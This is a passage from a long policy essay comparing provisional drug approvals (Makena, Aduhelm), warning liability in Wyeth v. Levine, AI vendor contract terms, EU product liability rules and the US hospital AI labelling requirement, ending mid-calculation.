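Makena is a brand of hydroxyprogesterone caproate, a synthetic hormone that doctors injected weekly in pregnant women who had already had a baby too early. Before 2011, pharmacies mixed the drug to order without FDA approval. The FDA approved Makena in February 2011, mainly because of one trial in 463 women. *Progesterone supplementation does not PROLONG pregnancy in women at risk* (2019) reports that 36.3% of those on the drug in that trial gave birth before 37 weeks, against 54.9% on placebo. Early birth was an indirect measure of the baby's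 health, which is what parents care about, and the FDA required the maker to test whether the drug improved it.

The confirmatory trial, PROLONG, included 1,708 women in nine countries. Birth before 35 weeks was about as common on the drug (11.0%) as on placebo (11.5%), according to the Center for Evidence-based Policy's *Hydroxyprogesterone Caproate (Makena) for Reducing the Risk of Preterm Birth* (2025). Rates of serious illness or death among the newborns were also similar, at 5.4% on the drug and 5.2% on placebo.

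Chance probably doesn't explain the conflict between the trials. For births before 37 weeks, the first trial found a 34% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 46%. The interval in the second trial, PROLONG, ran from a 12% reduction to a 28% increase. But the women in the two trials differed a great deal. In PROLONG's placebo group, 21.9% gave birth before 37 weeks, less than half the rate in the first trial's placebo group.

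The approval was partly responsible for that difference. By 2017 an estimated 75% of eligible American patients received the drug, and women who could get it from their doctors had little reason to risk a placebo. *Prevention of Preterm Birth with Progesterone* says the trial recruited poorly in the US for this reason. Only 22% of the participants were American, while 61% came from Russia and Ukraine. The approval therefore made the required study harder to run and its result easier to dispute. The FDA's advisers later compared subgroups of women and concluded that differences between the populations did not explain the conflicting results.

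### Between the failed trial and the withdrawal

The trial results appeared in October 2019, and the FDA's advisers voted 9 to 7 that month for withdrawal. But five of the six members who practised obstetrics voted to keep Makena on sale, according to MDedge (2020), and the two main specialist societies soon reaffirmed it as standard care. The FDA's drug center proposed withdrawal in 2020. The maker requested a hearing in December 2020, the agency agreed in August 2021, and the hearing took place in October 2022. KevinMD's *Depriving women of this drug is good public health* (2022) reports that the advisers then voted 14 to 1 for removal. The FDA withdrew its approval in April 2023, with immediate effect. Fortune (2023) notes that the agency had never before formally forced a drug approved on promising early data off the market. In earlier cases, the makers had withdrawn their drugs voluntarily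 once the FDA made its intentions clear.

Many doctors stopped prescribing Makena before it was withdrawn. *Incidence of Recurrent Preterm Birth Before and After the PROLONG Trial* (Packer, Freret and colleagues, 2026) covers about 3,500 patients with an earlier preterm birth in one large health system. The share who received the drug fell by about three-quarters before the withdrawal, from 23.6% before the trial results to 5.7% between October 2020 and February 2023. The system may not have been typical, since its starting rate was far below the national estimate of 75%.

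It is less clear what the doctors were responding to. Packer's team left out the year after the trial results to give practice time to change, and their second period begins at about the time the FDA proposed withdrawing the drug. Doctors could therefore have known about both the failed trial and the proposed withdrawal when treating nearly all the later patients. The pandemic may also have made weekly injections less attractive. *Changes in use of 17-OHPC after the PROLONG trial* (Futterman, Gilroy and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 141 doctors, who were less likely to recommend the drug than before the trial, but their answers concerned hypothetical patients.

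Preterm births in the health system did not rise significantly, which Packer and colleagues read as support for PROLONG. Their study was too small to provide much. Suppose the drug really did prevent a third of births before 37 weeks, and that the women who received it had an average risk of about 24%. Taking it away from 17.9% of patients would then have raised the overall rate by

0.179 × 1/3 × 24% ≈ 1.4 percentage points.

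The observed rise of 1.3 points, from 23.2% to 24.5%, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37). These figures are about as likely if Makena works as if it doesn't, so the case against it has to depend on the randomised trial.

Use also fell in Medicaid, but the drug remained expensive. The Center for Evidence-based Policy found that at least 66,000 Medicaid patients received it between 2019 and 2021, and put the program's spending on it at $362.3 million. About 98% of that went to the Makena brand, although generics made up more than half of the claims in the states with usable data.

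Institutions moved more slowly than doctors. Cleveland Clinic's *Clinical Implications of the PROLONG Study* says the hospital continued to discuss the drug's benefits for selected women when counselling patients after the trial. Its talking points included the trial's limitations and the fact that Makena was still on the market. In KFF Health News's *Call For FDA To Withdraw Preterm Birth Drug Divides Doctors and Insurers*, a spokesperson for the American insurers' trade group said the group found the larger, newer trial convincing. Yet private health plans kept covering Makena without restrictions, according to Pink Sheet's *Makena's Reimbursement Coverage Remained Unchanged After Confirmatory Trial Failure*. The Tufts Medical Center researchers who analysed the plans' policies suggested that the FDA might be encouraging this inaction by leaving the drug on sale. The lack of an alternative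 treatment may also have mattered.

The withdrawal changed these policies. The Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine had earlier accepted continued use in high-risk patients, but its *Response to the Food and Drug Administration's withdrawal of 17-alpha hydroxyprogesterone caproate* told doctors to stop using the drug and not to order it from compounding pharmacies. The insurer Point32Health refused new requests immediately and stopped paying for all versions, including compounded ones, that July. The failed trial and the FDA's proposal had been enough to change many individual doctors' prescribing, while the organisations that wrote guidance or paid for the drug largely kept their policies until the approval was withdrawn.

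Cancer doctors seem to have reacted similarly. Craven (2025), in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval*, reports on drugs that lost their approval for one use but kept it for another, so doctors could still prescribe them for the failed use. Prescribing still dropped quickly once the confirmatory trials came out negative. But a failed trial is easy to act on. For most of an accelerated approval, doctors are still waiting for the trial result, and in Makena's case that period lasted eight years.

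### Aduhelm: approved and hardly used

The FDA approved Aduhelm (aducanumab) in June 2021 because it removes deposits of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Evidence that this slowed patients' decline was inconclusive. The label was soon narrowed to people in the early stages of the disease, the group the trials had studied.

Several large health systems then refused to offer the drug, citing doubts about its safety and effectiveness. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* names Mount Sinai, Mass General Brigham, the University of Michigan, the Department of Veterans Affairs and Cleveland Clinic, which kept offering Makena to selected patients.

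Biogen, Aduhelm's maker, had set a price of $56,000 per patient per year. Critics feared for Medicare's finances because there were millions of potential patients. *Estimated Annual Spending on Aducanumab in the US Medicare Program* (Mafi, Leng and colleagues, 2022) reports that Biogen responded by cutting the price to $28,200. Medicare had already raised its monthly premium for 2022 by $21.60 in anticipation of the cost, so people who would never take Aduhelm were paying for it before anyone had shown that it worked.

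Medicare can decline to cover a drug the FDA has approved. It covers treatments that are "reasonable and necessary" (Cummings, 2022, *Public Policy Should Foster Alzheimer's Treatment Availability*), and it can decide nationally whether a drug meets that standard and for whom. In 2022 it limited coverage of Aduhelm to patients in qualifying studies. Of the 131 comments on the proposal, about 77 either opposed coverage or wanted it tied to further evidence. Cummings objected that policy should make Alzheimer's treatments more available, and the Alzheimer's Association campaigned for coverage and a lower price. Medicare's premium fell by $5.20 the next year.

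Only Biogen had been required to study the drug, but under Medicare's decision a clinic would be paid for treating a patient with it only if the treatment was part of a study. This resembles Medicare's 2007 limit on anemia drugs in cancer care. It is hard to tell how much the decision added, because the hospitals had begun refusing the drug before Medicare decided. Their refusals and Medicare's doubts probably reinforced each other, since a hospital takes a large financial risk if it buys a $28,200 drug without knowing whether the main insurer will cover it.

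The history of a later drug suggests that coverage was important. In July 2023 lecanemab, which also targets amyloid, became the first treatment of this kind with broad Medicare coverage, according to *Disparities in Early Lecanemab Uptake Among US Medicare Beneficiaries*. The FDA had just converted lecanemab's accelerated approval into a regular one. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling Aduhelm and end the drug's confirmatory trial, so the trial never established whether Aduhelm worked.

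### Why the same caveat had different effects

Makena and Aduhelm formally carried the same caveat, so it doesn't explain why Cleveland Clinic treated them differently. Several other explanations are plausible. Makena had one clearly positive trial, on an outcome doctors could see for themselves, and had been in routine use for years, while Aduhelm was new and its trials were inconclusive. As with montelukast, doctors seem to have demanded more evidence to start using a drug than to continue using it.

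Price probably contributed, because an insurer could ignore the cost of Makena more easily than Medicare could ignore the cost of Aduhelm. Makena's list price of $803 a week came to roughly $13,000 to $16,000 per pregnancy, but that was for a single course of treatment, and thousands of women a year needed it rather than millions.

The word "unconfirmed" affected patients only when someone who controlled access to the drug acted on it. Hospitals and Medicare did so early for Aduhelm. For Makena, individual doctors did so after the failed trial, while insurers waited for the FDA to act.

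Doctors may also not know that an approval is provisional. *Physicians' Trust in the FDA's Use of Product-Specific Pathways* reports that 9% of 716 physicians surveyed called themselves very familiar with how the FDA approves brand-name drugs, and 12% said they were not familiar at all. *Physician-Patient Communication about Novel Drugs and High-Risk Medical Devices* explained the evidence behind accelerated approval to the doctors it surveyed before asking about it, because the researchers did not expect all of them to know. *Pharmacists' Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards* found that 83% of pharmacists wrongly believed FDA approval requires results to be statistically significant, clinically significant or both. Fewer than 10% of the pharmacists contacted took part, and those who did were unusually well trained, so the true figure could be higher. None of the three surveys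 directly tested whether doctors can tell a provisional approval from a full one.

### How often makers finish the studies

In the FDA's latest figures, drug makers were on schedule with 70% of 1,636 open postmarket requirements and 80% of 386 voluntary commitments as of September 30, 2024, according to RAPS's *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule*. The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* defines "on schedule" broadly, including studies that have not begun if their planned start date has not passed.

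Older study requirements give a better idea of eventual outcomes. Of the 316 that the FDA set in fiscal year 2018, makers had completed 35% six to seven years later and were behind schedule on another 24%. The agency also did not receive 13% of the annual progress reports due in fiscal 2024.

Confirmatory trials for accelerated approvals have a worse record. *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* examined 177 required trials for approvals between 2012 and 2021. The FDA typically allowed 3.5 years for a trial. Of the 100 trials that makers had finished or should have finished by September 2021, 54 were late, including 46% of those for cancer drugs and 13 of the 14 for blood diseases. MedCity News cites an estimate that Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on drugs with overdue confirmatory trials.

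Even after a confirmatory trial is complete, a drug can move from accelerated to regular approval without evidence that patients live longer or better. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* followed drugs approved from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, 19 of 46 had not improved survival or quality of life in their confirmatory trials, and 7 had no results yet. The FDA based 60% of its conversions to regular approval on surrogate measures.

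Drugmakers promise even less in voluntary commitments. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* found that only 15% of those attached to drugs approved between 2009 and 2012 were clinical studies. Most concerned product quality, and while these may be useful, they can't show doctors whether the drug works.

### What the 2022 reform changed

Congress responded to these delays in December 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA). The law lets the FDA specify details of a confirmatory trial and require the trial to be under way before accelerated approval. It also requires makers to report progress every 180 days and simplifies the procedure for withdrawing a drug whose maker does not carry out the required study with due diligence.

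The requirement to start confirmatory trials early seems to have changed what makers do. Of 11 novel products that received accelerated approval in 2023, all but one, a vaccine for a tropical disease, had a confirmatory study running or finished, according to Citeline's *FDORA Effect?*. In March 2024 the FDA rejected two Regeneron applications for a blood cancer drug because the confirmatory trials had not progressed enough, as Fierce Pharma's *'Most' cancer meds approved under FDA's accelerated pathway couldn't prove survival benefit* reports. The requirement influences makers because it applies before the FDA has granted the approval they want.

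Starting the confirmatory trial before accelerated approval probably shortens the wait for regular approval. FDA data on cancer drugs show an average of three years between the two approvals when the trial was already running, compared with 4.9 years when it began later, according to Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway*. Some of that gap may exist because companies start early when a trial is easy to run. The averages also cover only drugs that received regular approval.

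Makena shows the limits of this remedy. PROLONG began in 2009, more than a year before the approval, but did not finish until 2018 because the approval made it hard to recruit American patients. The FDA's *Project Confirm* acknowledges the general problem and says drug makers often respond by running the confirmatory trial in patients at an earlier stage of treatment. That makes recruitment easier but leaves some doubt about whether the drug works in the patients for whom the FDA approved it.

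Results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. A January 2025 review by the US health department's inspector general found concerns with 3 of 24 accelerated approvals, two of which are now off the market, according to the software vendor IntuitionLabs. The same account says that the cancer drug Tazverik was withdrawn for both its approved uses in June 2026 after its confirmatory trial revealed a safety problem, so the required trial served its purpose. But RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports that researchers who examined 385 cancer drug approvals from 2006 to 2025 worry that the FDA now uses the accelerated route too little, while approvals based on trials without a comparison group are increasing. If the agency gives a drug regular approval on early evidence, the maker may not have to run a confirmatory trial.

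### A confirmatory study for a model replaced within months

The FDA typically allows 3.5 years for a confirmatory trial, which is about three times as long as many AI models stay on the market. A developer on that schedule could still owe studies on several models that nobody uses any more.

Some studies of AI models could be much faster, because a busy service handles more cases in a week than most drug trials do in years. Suppose a bank uses a model to approve loans, and a regulator wants to know whether the model raises the default rate from 2% to 3%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the study needs

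(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / 0.01² ≈ 3,800 loans

in each group. A bank that makes 1,000 loans a day, half of them with the model, would have enough in eight days. But it might then have to wait a year to see who defaults, and by that time the developer may have replaced the model. If the outcome were instead whether a customer's form contained an error, which staff could check the same day, the study would be over in less than two weeks.

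A short study is therefore realistic for harms that appear quickly. For slow ones, the regulator would have to rely on an early sign, such as missed payments in the first month, and accept the uncertainty that came with Makena and Aduhelm. It could also attach the study requirement to a use, such as loan approval, so that each new model inherits the unfinished study. Results from the old model would then apply only to the extent that the new one behaves similarly, which someone would have to test.

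A later trial needs a comparison group that is set aside from the start. Once every bank has adopted a model, few will agree to go without it for a study, just as few American women would agree to take a placebo once Makena was standard care. A staged release would help if the regulator chose at random which banks got the model first.

An expiry date would give developers less to gain from delay. Makena's approval lasted until the FDA withdrew it, so each month of hearings allowed another month of sales. If permission to sell a model for loan approval lapsed after six months without results, the developer would have a strong reason to finish the study. But a slow study could take a useful model off the market, and deployers would have to switch at short notice.

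Large customers could act without waiting for the regulator. A government department that buys AI services could pay for an unconfirmed use only where the deployer records outcomes for the study, as Medicare did with Aduhelm. How well this works depends on the customer's share of the market. Medicare insures most Americans old enough to be at high risk of Alzheimer's, but an AI developer with many other customers could do without the department's business.

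## The Phenergan lawsuit: who pays when a warning is ignored

A warning helps decide who pays when a product injures somebody, so the maker has a reason to write one even if doctors, clinics and insurers ignore it. The best-known American case on this point concerns Phenergan, a nausea drug that a clinic injected in the most dangerous of the permitted ways.

### One injection and $7.4 million

Phenergan causes irreversible gangrene if it enters an artery. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), clinicians could inject it into a muscle, let it drip into a vein with saline ("IV drip"), or push it straight into a vein with a syringe ("IV push"). The drip removes almost all of the danger, because saline doesn't flow properly if the needle has missed the vein. With a push, even a careful and experienced clinician will occasionally expose an artery to the drug.

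In April 2000 Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a clinic with a migraine and nausea. An injection of Phenergan into a muscle did not relieve the nausea, so she returned later that day, and a physician assistant gave her a second dose by IV push. The drug reached an artery, and doctors amputated her right hand and then her forearm.

Levine settled with the clinic and the physician assistant, then sued Wyeth, the drug's maker. The label warned that injection into an artery was likely to lead to gangrene and amputation, and it called for "extreme care." It also described injection through the tubing of a working infusion set as "usually preferable." Levine argued that the label should have instructed clinicians to use the drip instead of the push. The jury found the warning inadequate and held Wyeth responsible for the injury, despite the physician assistant's mistakes.

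The jury set damages at $7.4 million. The trial court reduced this to account for the earlier settlement, leaving Wyeth to pay about $6.7 million. If the court subtracted the whole settlement, the clinic's side paid about $700,000, less than a tenth of the total, although the clinic had chosen how to give the drug. After settling, the doctor wrote to Levine accepting responsibility, and the doctor and the assistant agreed to testify for her against Wyeth.

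### Why the FDA's approval did not protect Wyeth

Wyeth's main defense was that the FDA had approved the label. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected it by 6 votes to 3.

Wyeth first argued that it could not have satisfied both the Vermont jury and the FDA, since a maker normally needs the agency's permission to change a label. But an FDA rule lets a maker strengthen a warning before seeking approval. Levine presented evidence of at least 20 earlier amputations, and Wyeth had known of the first since 1967, so the company had grounds to use the rule. The Court would have excused Wyeth only if it had shown clear evidence that the FDA would have refused the change.

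The company also argued that such verdicts obstruct Congress's plan to leave labels to an expert agency. The majority replied that Congress had known about these suits for 70 years and never barred them for prescription drugs, although in 1976 it had overridden some state rules on medical devices. The majority also reasoned that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, and that makers knew more about their own products, especially once sales had begun.

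Later rulings made liability depend more on who controls the label. In 2011 the Court held that patients cannot sue the makers of generic drugs for failing to warn, because federal rules determine what a generic label contains. In 2019 it held that a judge, not a jury, decides whether the FDA would have refused a stronger warning.

A law on AI approvals would also have to settle whether the developer may change a caveat. If the regulator dictates the wording and forbids changes, the developer can argue that a weak caveat isn't its fault. That argument is much weaker if the developer may strengthen the caveat at any time.

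### Would a seventh warning have helped?

Justice Alito, writing for the three dissenters, doubted that a stronger label could have saved Levine's arm. He counted six warnings that the assistant had disregarded. She injected a double dose into the crook of the elbow, where arteries lie close to the surface, and continued while Levine complained of burning. The assistant later testified that hitting an artery "never crossed my mind." A critic named Conko, quoted in Drug Discovery News' *U.S. Supreme Court rules against Wyeth in drug labeling case*, also argued that stronger warnings would not have prevented the injury.

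This is a serious objection, but warnings are not interchangeable. Most of the label listed things clinicians should avoid. An instruction to use the drip would have given them one thing to do that removed nearly all the danger. The British studies described earlier found that prescribing fell more when the regulator restricted a drug's use than when it told doctors to "be aware" of a risk. Still, someone who had not taken in six warnings might well have missed a seventh. A plain instruction might have worked if a manager at the clinic had read it and banned the push method for everyone.

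Alito also objected to letting juries judge drug labels, because they see the injured patient but not the patients who benefited. The clinic had used IV push to help Levine quickly when she was vomiting and in severe pain and other treatments had failed. Alito listed 20 chemotherapy drugs from a class he considered much more dangerous than Phenergan, and only two had labels that prohibited IV push. He feared that juries in 50 states would make conflicting demands. Wyeth also called for a single national standard, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Supreme Court rules against Wyeth*. The majority answered that the jury had found the warning too weak but had not dictated a replacement, so Wyeth could choose how to strengthen it.

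### What an adequate warning is worth to the maker

If the jury had found the warning adequate, the learned intermediary rule would probably have protected Wyeth. Most American states apply this rule, which requires a drug maker to warn only the prescriber. A patient harmed in a way the label properly warned about must therefore seek compensation from the doctor or clinic, and must usually show that the care they received fell below professional standards.

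The rule makes sense when the prescriber is better placed to prevent the harm, since a doctor knows the patient and can choose how to give the drug. But it makes the maker's liability depend heavily on wording. A better-worded label could have saved Wyeth $6.7 million. Levine had already settled with the clinic, so she would have borne that loss herself.

This gives makers a reason to warn about everything. Adding a warning is worthwhile for the maker when

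*p* × *S* > *k*

where *p* is the chance that the warning will defeat a claim, *S* is the size of the claim, and *k* is what the warning costs the maker. With a claim of $7.4 million and a chance of 1 in 10,000, the warning is worth $740, which is probably more than an extra line of small print costs.

However, each added warning takes up the reader's attention, not the maker's. Suppose a busy clinician takes in ten points from a label, more or less at random. The clinician then has a 50% chance of noticing a vital warning if the label lists 20 points, but only a 10% chance if it lists 100.

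The same inequality suggests why Wyeth did not add a warning against IV push. A warning against a popular use can cost sales, which makes *k* large. Phenergan's label devoted almost a page to Tubex, a syringe system that clinicians used only for IV push, so the warning would have undercut one of the ways Wyeth supplied the drug. Fear of lawsuits therefore encourages cheap warnings about remote risks more than expensive ones about common uses.

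It is harder to establish how much long labels dilute important warnings. The drug studies described earlier measured the effects of new warnings, but didn't compare long labels with short ones. The assistant's testimony is consistent with dilution, but the assistant may also never have read the label, in which case a shorter one would not have helped. The FDA also wants reasonable evidence behind each warning on a drug label and can reject a change, whereas an AI developer can usually add as many disclaimers as it likes.

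### The case for keeping makers liable

The U.S. Supreme Court majority took a more favorable view of lawsuits, saying that they uncover unknown hazards, encourage makers to disclose risks promptly, and motivate injured people to come forward. The history recounted in the dissent gives this view some support. In 1975, FDA officials proposed that clinicians stop using Phenergan in the Tubex syringe, and an official said that malpractice suits had drawn the agency's attention to the problem.

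The lawsuits did not stop the amputations, though, which continued for another 25 years after the FDA and Wyeth agreed on better instructions. Perhaps there were too few claims to outweigh the benefit of leaving the label alone, or perhaps Wyeth expected the FDA's approval to protect it from liability. The $7.4 million verdict gave drug makers a reason to doubt that protection.

Liability should also make users more careful, but only about risks they know of. The assistant and her clinic could already have faced a malpractice claim in 2000. She did not think choosing the drip would reduce the risk, so under the compliance rule set out earlier, a larger potential loss would not have changed her choice. Warnings and liability work best together, because users learn from the warning which precaution matters and liability gives them a reason to take it.

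### Which losses AI contracts pass to the deployer

AI developers can shift losses by contract without having to prove that they gave an adequate warning. An older version of OpenAI's business contract made the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for checking their accuracy, "including by utilizing human review as appropriate." This wording doesn't specify which outputs need review or what a reviewer should look for.

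ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a summary from a website that tracks companies' contracts, reports that a customer can recover at most what it paid OpenAI in the previous twelve months. If a deployer pays $24,000 a year and a faulty output leads to a $1 million claim against it, it can recover no more than 2.4% of its loss from OpenAI, even if the fault lay in the model. ConductAtlas also quotes a clause in which OpenAI accepts no liability for test versions of its services. OpenAI's *Merchant feed terms of service*, which apply to shops that supply it with product listings, limit its total liability to $1,000.

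An injured patient or borrower has not signed any of these contracts and may still be able to sue the developer. But the developer may be able to recover the cost from the deployer. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI's business terms require users to pay for third-party claims that arise from their use of its services, including OpenAI's legal costs. Courts may not enforce every such clause.

In its *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, OpenAI promises to cover customers who build on its models if someone claims that the output infringes intellectual property. This division of risk is reasonable, since the developer chose the training data and the deployer can't inspect it. But there are exceptions, including one quoted by ConductAtlas that applies when the customer modified the output or combined it with products from elsewhere. Read literally, it could exclude many deployers, because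 they often build a model into their own software. ConductAtlas also quotes a contract from xAI, another developer, that limits customers with infringement claims to the remedies in a single section.

Companies have set similar terms for AI agents, which can buy things or move money on a user's behalf. Under changes that ConductAtlas dates to September 2026, OpenAI's users must give their agents clear instructions, set limits, monitor what the agents do, and accept liability for the transactions. The bank JPMorgan also makes clients bear the losses from its AI agent, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). A user can easily set a spending limit, but monitoring every action is much harder and would defeat much of the purpose of having an agent.

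### What changes in Europe on 9 December 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Software counts as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, and an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. The rules take effect through national laws, not all of which are ready. Austria's bill had not reached parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

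The directive limits how far a warning protects the manufacturer. Courts must consider a product's labelling and instructions, but the European Parliament and Council state in the preamble that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer cannot escape liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects." Courts judge a product by the safety the public is entitled to expect, taking into account foreseeable misuse, such as mistakes from lack of concentration. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes. Manufacturers therefore have less incentive to overwarn.

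A professional's mistake also matters less. Under the articles that the European Parliament and Council adopted, a manufacturer's liability to the injured person does not shrink because someone else contributed to the harm. If a defective AI model and a careless hospital together injured a patient, the hospital's fault would not reduce what the developer owed the patient, though the patient's own negligence could.

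Contracts can't limit an injured person's rights under the directive either. They may still affect how companies divide the compensation, which the directive leaves largely to national law. A deployer can also count as a manufacturer if it sells the product under its own name or substantially modifies it. A hospital that fine-tunes a model could therefore take on the developer's liability along with its own if the change creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

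Outsiders have difficulty proving that an AI model is defective. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect is likely, and the court must then presume one unless the manufacturer disproves it. Manufacturers also have a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defense could matter a great deal for AI models, whose developers often learn about failures only after release.

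Many of the harms people fear from AI fall outside the directive, which covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property and data. Discrimination, privacy violations and purely financial losses do not trigger liability by themselves. A job applicant rejected by a biased model would have to rely on another law, as would a client whose AI agent loses money. The EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back.

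### The American position is unsettled

American courts have not settled when an AI developer must warn. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue claims, including failure to warn, against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company has since settled, and that courts have refused to give chatbots the legal immunity that websites have for their users' posts.

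More cases are pending. OpenAI has asked a Florida court to dismiss a suit over a mass shooting, arguing that it had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (Gibson, 2026) describes three suits filed in October that include product liability claims. In most of these disputes the developer dealt directly with the public, with no doctor or other professional in between, so the usual reason for the learned intermediary rule is missing.

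Two bills in Congress would assign liability differently. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from certain lawsuits when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their model to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish information about how the model works and where it fails. This closely resembles the learned intermediary rule, and it would leave more of the risk with professionals. Courts already sanction lawyers for filing citations that AI invented. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced that September, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over inadequate warnings.

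### A test for caveats that inform and caveats that shift blame

To tell whether a caveat informs deployers or mainly protects the developer, it helps to ask whether it names a particular use, failure and precaution, whether the deployer can reasonably take that precaution, and whether the party best able to prevent the harm bears the loss.

| Caveat | Specific? | Can the user act on it? | Does the loss fall on the party best able to prevent the harm? |
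|---|---|---|---|
| Phenergan: take "extreme care" to avoid arteries | Names the injury but not the safest method | Only partly, since careful clinicians still hit arteries | Disputed: Wyeth paid most, but the clinic chose the method |
| Phenergan: use a drip, not a push (hypothetical) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the clinic pays for ignoring it |
| Antidepressants: see young patients weekly at first | Yes | Often not, because visits are costly and specialists scarce | Unclear, since doctors may face lawsuits over visits they can't provide |
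| OpenAI's older contract: human review "as appropriate" | No | Only by guessing what to check | Not when the fault is in the model |

The third question is usually the hardest, but comparing costs can help. Suppose 500 banks use a model with a flaw that costs each of them an average of $3,000 a year. Each bank could review the outputs for $5,000 a year, or the developer could fix the flaw once for $400,000. If a caveat leaves the loss with the banks, none will pay for review, and the flaw will keep costing them a total of $1.5 million a year. If the developer bears the loss, it will fix the model. Even a specific warning that the banks could act on would therefore be the wrong remedy here.

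The answer changes if the harm depends on local conditions, such as when one bank uses the model for a type of loan the developer never tested. The bank can stop using the model for those loans more cheaply than the developer can test every possible use, so the bank should bear the loss, provided the developer disclosed which types of loan it had tested.

A regulator could apply this test when it approves a model. A caveat would count in the developer's defense only if it named the untested use and a precaution that deployers could realistically take, and if the developer could not have removed the hazard more cheaply itself. A general statement that the model may make mistakes would not protect the developer.

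## AI labels in US hospitals

Since January 2025, companies that sell certified record-keeping software to US hospitals have had to label the predictive models in it. Hospitals can look up each model's purpose, training data and known limits. The requirement ends on December 28, 2026. The regulator that wrote it found no evidence that anyone used the labels, and developers complained about the cost.

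Hospital staff keep patients' files in software called an electronic health record (EHR). Many EHRs also contain models that make predictions from those files. One model might alert a nurse that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Another might estimate how likely a patient is to return to hospital soon after going home. The hospital is the deployer, and the company that supplies its EHR often supplies the model too.

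### What the label contained

The labels came from HTI-1, a rule issued by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the US health department that certifies EHR software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in certain Medicare programs. According to a later ONC proposal in the Federal Register (2025), 96% of hospitals had it in 2021. Few developers could do without certification, so ONC had real power over them. In its *HTI-1 Final Rule*, ONC describes the requirements as the first of their kind for transparency about predictive algorithms in certified health software.

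Developers had to supply 31 facts, or "source attributes", about each model. Covington's *HHS proposes changes to the health IT certification program* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists among these the model's intended use, intended patients and known risks. Another was external validation, meaning tests on data from somewhere other than where the developer built the model. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a website about AI in medicine, adds that the label had to disclose who paid for the tool. HTI-1 also required developers to manage the risks of the models they supplied.

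ONC certified the software's functions, one of which was to show the label. It did not judge whether a model's benefits outweighed its risks, as the FDA does with drugs. In that respect the labels were closer to the system cards that developers publish with frontier models than to drug labels. A hospital could still switch on a model whose label reported poor results, or use a model on patients it was not meant for.

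ONC expected hospitals to use the labels to compare models, pick the more accurate ones and treat patients better as a result. For sepsis alone, it forecast savings of up to $3 billion over ten years.

### Did anyone open the labels?

In December 2025, within a year of the labels first appearing, ONC proposed a rule called HTI-5 that would abolish them. It wrote in the Federal Register that it had "no publicly available evidence" that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened or edited a label. It also knew of no public evidence that the labels had led hospitals to remove a poor model or to test a model on their own patients. ONC concluded that it had been wrong to assume hospitals would find the information valuable, and that the benefits it had forecast were not appearing.

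This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a year is a short time to study a new label and publish the results. To support its statement about what clinicians do, ONC cited a letter from the developers' trade group, whose members had to pay for the labels. The group wrote in April 2025, when the labels had been in use for less than four months, that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the information while treating patients. The claim is still plausible, because a doctor looking at a sepsis alert has a patient to examine, and a description of the training data would not help much.

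Software can record how often people open a screen. ONC's proposal relies on counts of this kind for a different feature, which lets staff compare a patient's medication lists from different sources. Customers of Epic, a large EHR company, used it to reconcile 66 million medications. The counts come from developers' test results for 2024, which are too early to include the labels.

Even an accurate count of views could understate a label's effect. Suppose 1,000 clinicians at a hospital each see five alerts a day, while a committee reads the labels of the hospital's 20 models once a year. The committee would read one label for about every 91,000 alerts. But if it switched off the worst model after reading that model's label, the label would have changed the care of every patient the model was scoring.

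ONC's HTI-1 rule was partly written for the hospital committees that choose AI models. When ONC finalized it, Healthcare Dive reported that developers were to give "a limited set of identified users" access to the labels. The forecast savings also depended on organizations choosing better models, and clinicians don't make that choice at the bedside. So the finding that busy clinicians skip the labels does not settle whether the labels affect what hospitals do. ONC's stronger point is that it had no evidence of administrators using them either.

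An experiment would say more than a count about whether a label changes clinicians' reliance on a model. Researchers could give clinicians the same written cases with the same AI advice, some of it wrong, and show half of them a label stating that nobody had tested the model on patients like these. The outcome would be how often each group followed the wrong advice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50%, the experiment would need about

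(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 384 judgments

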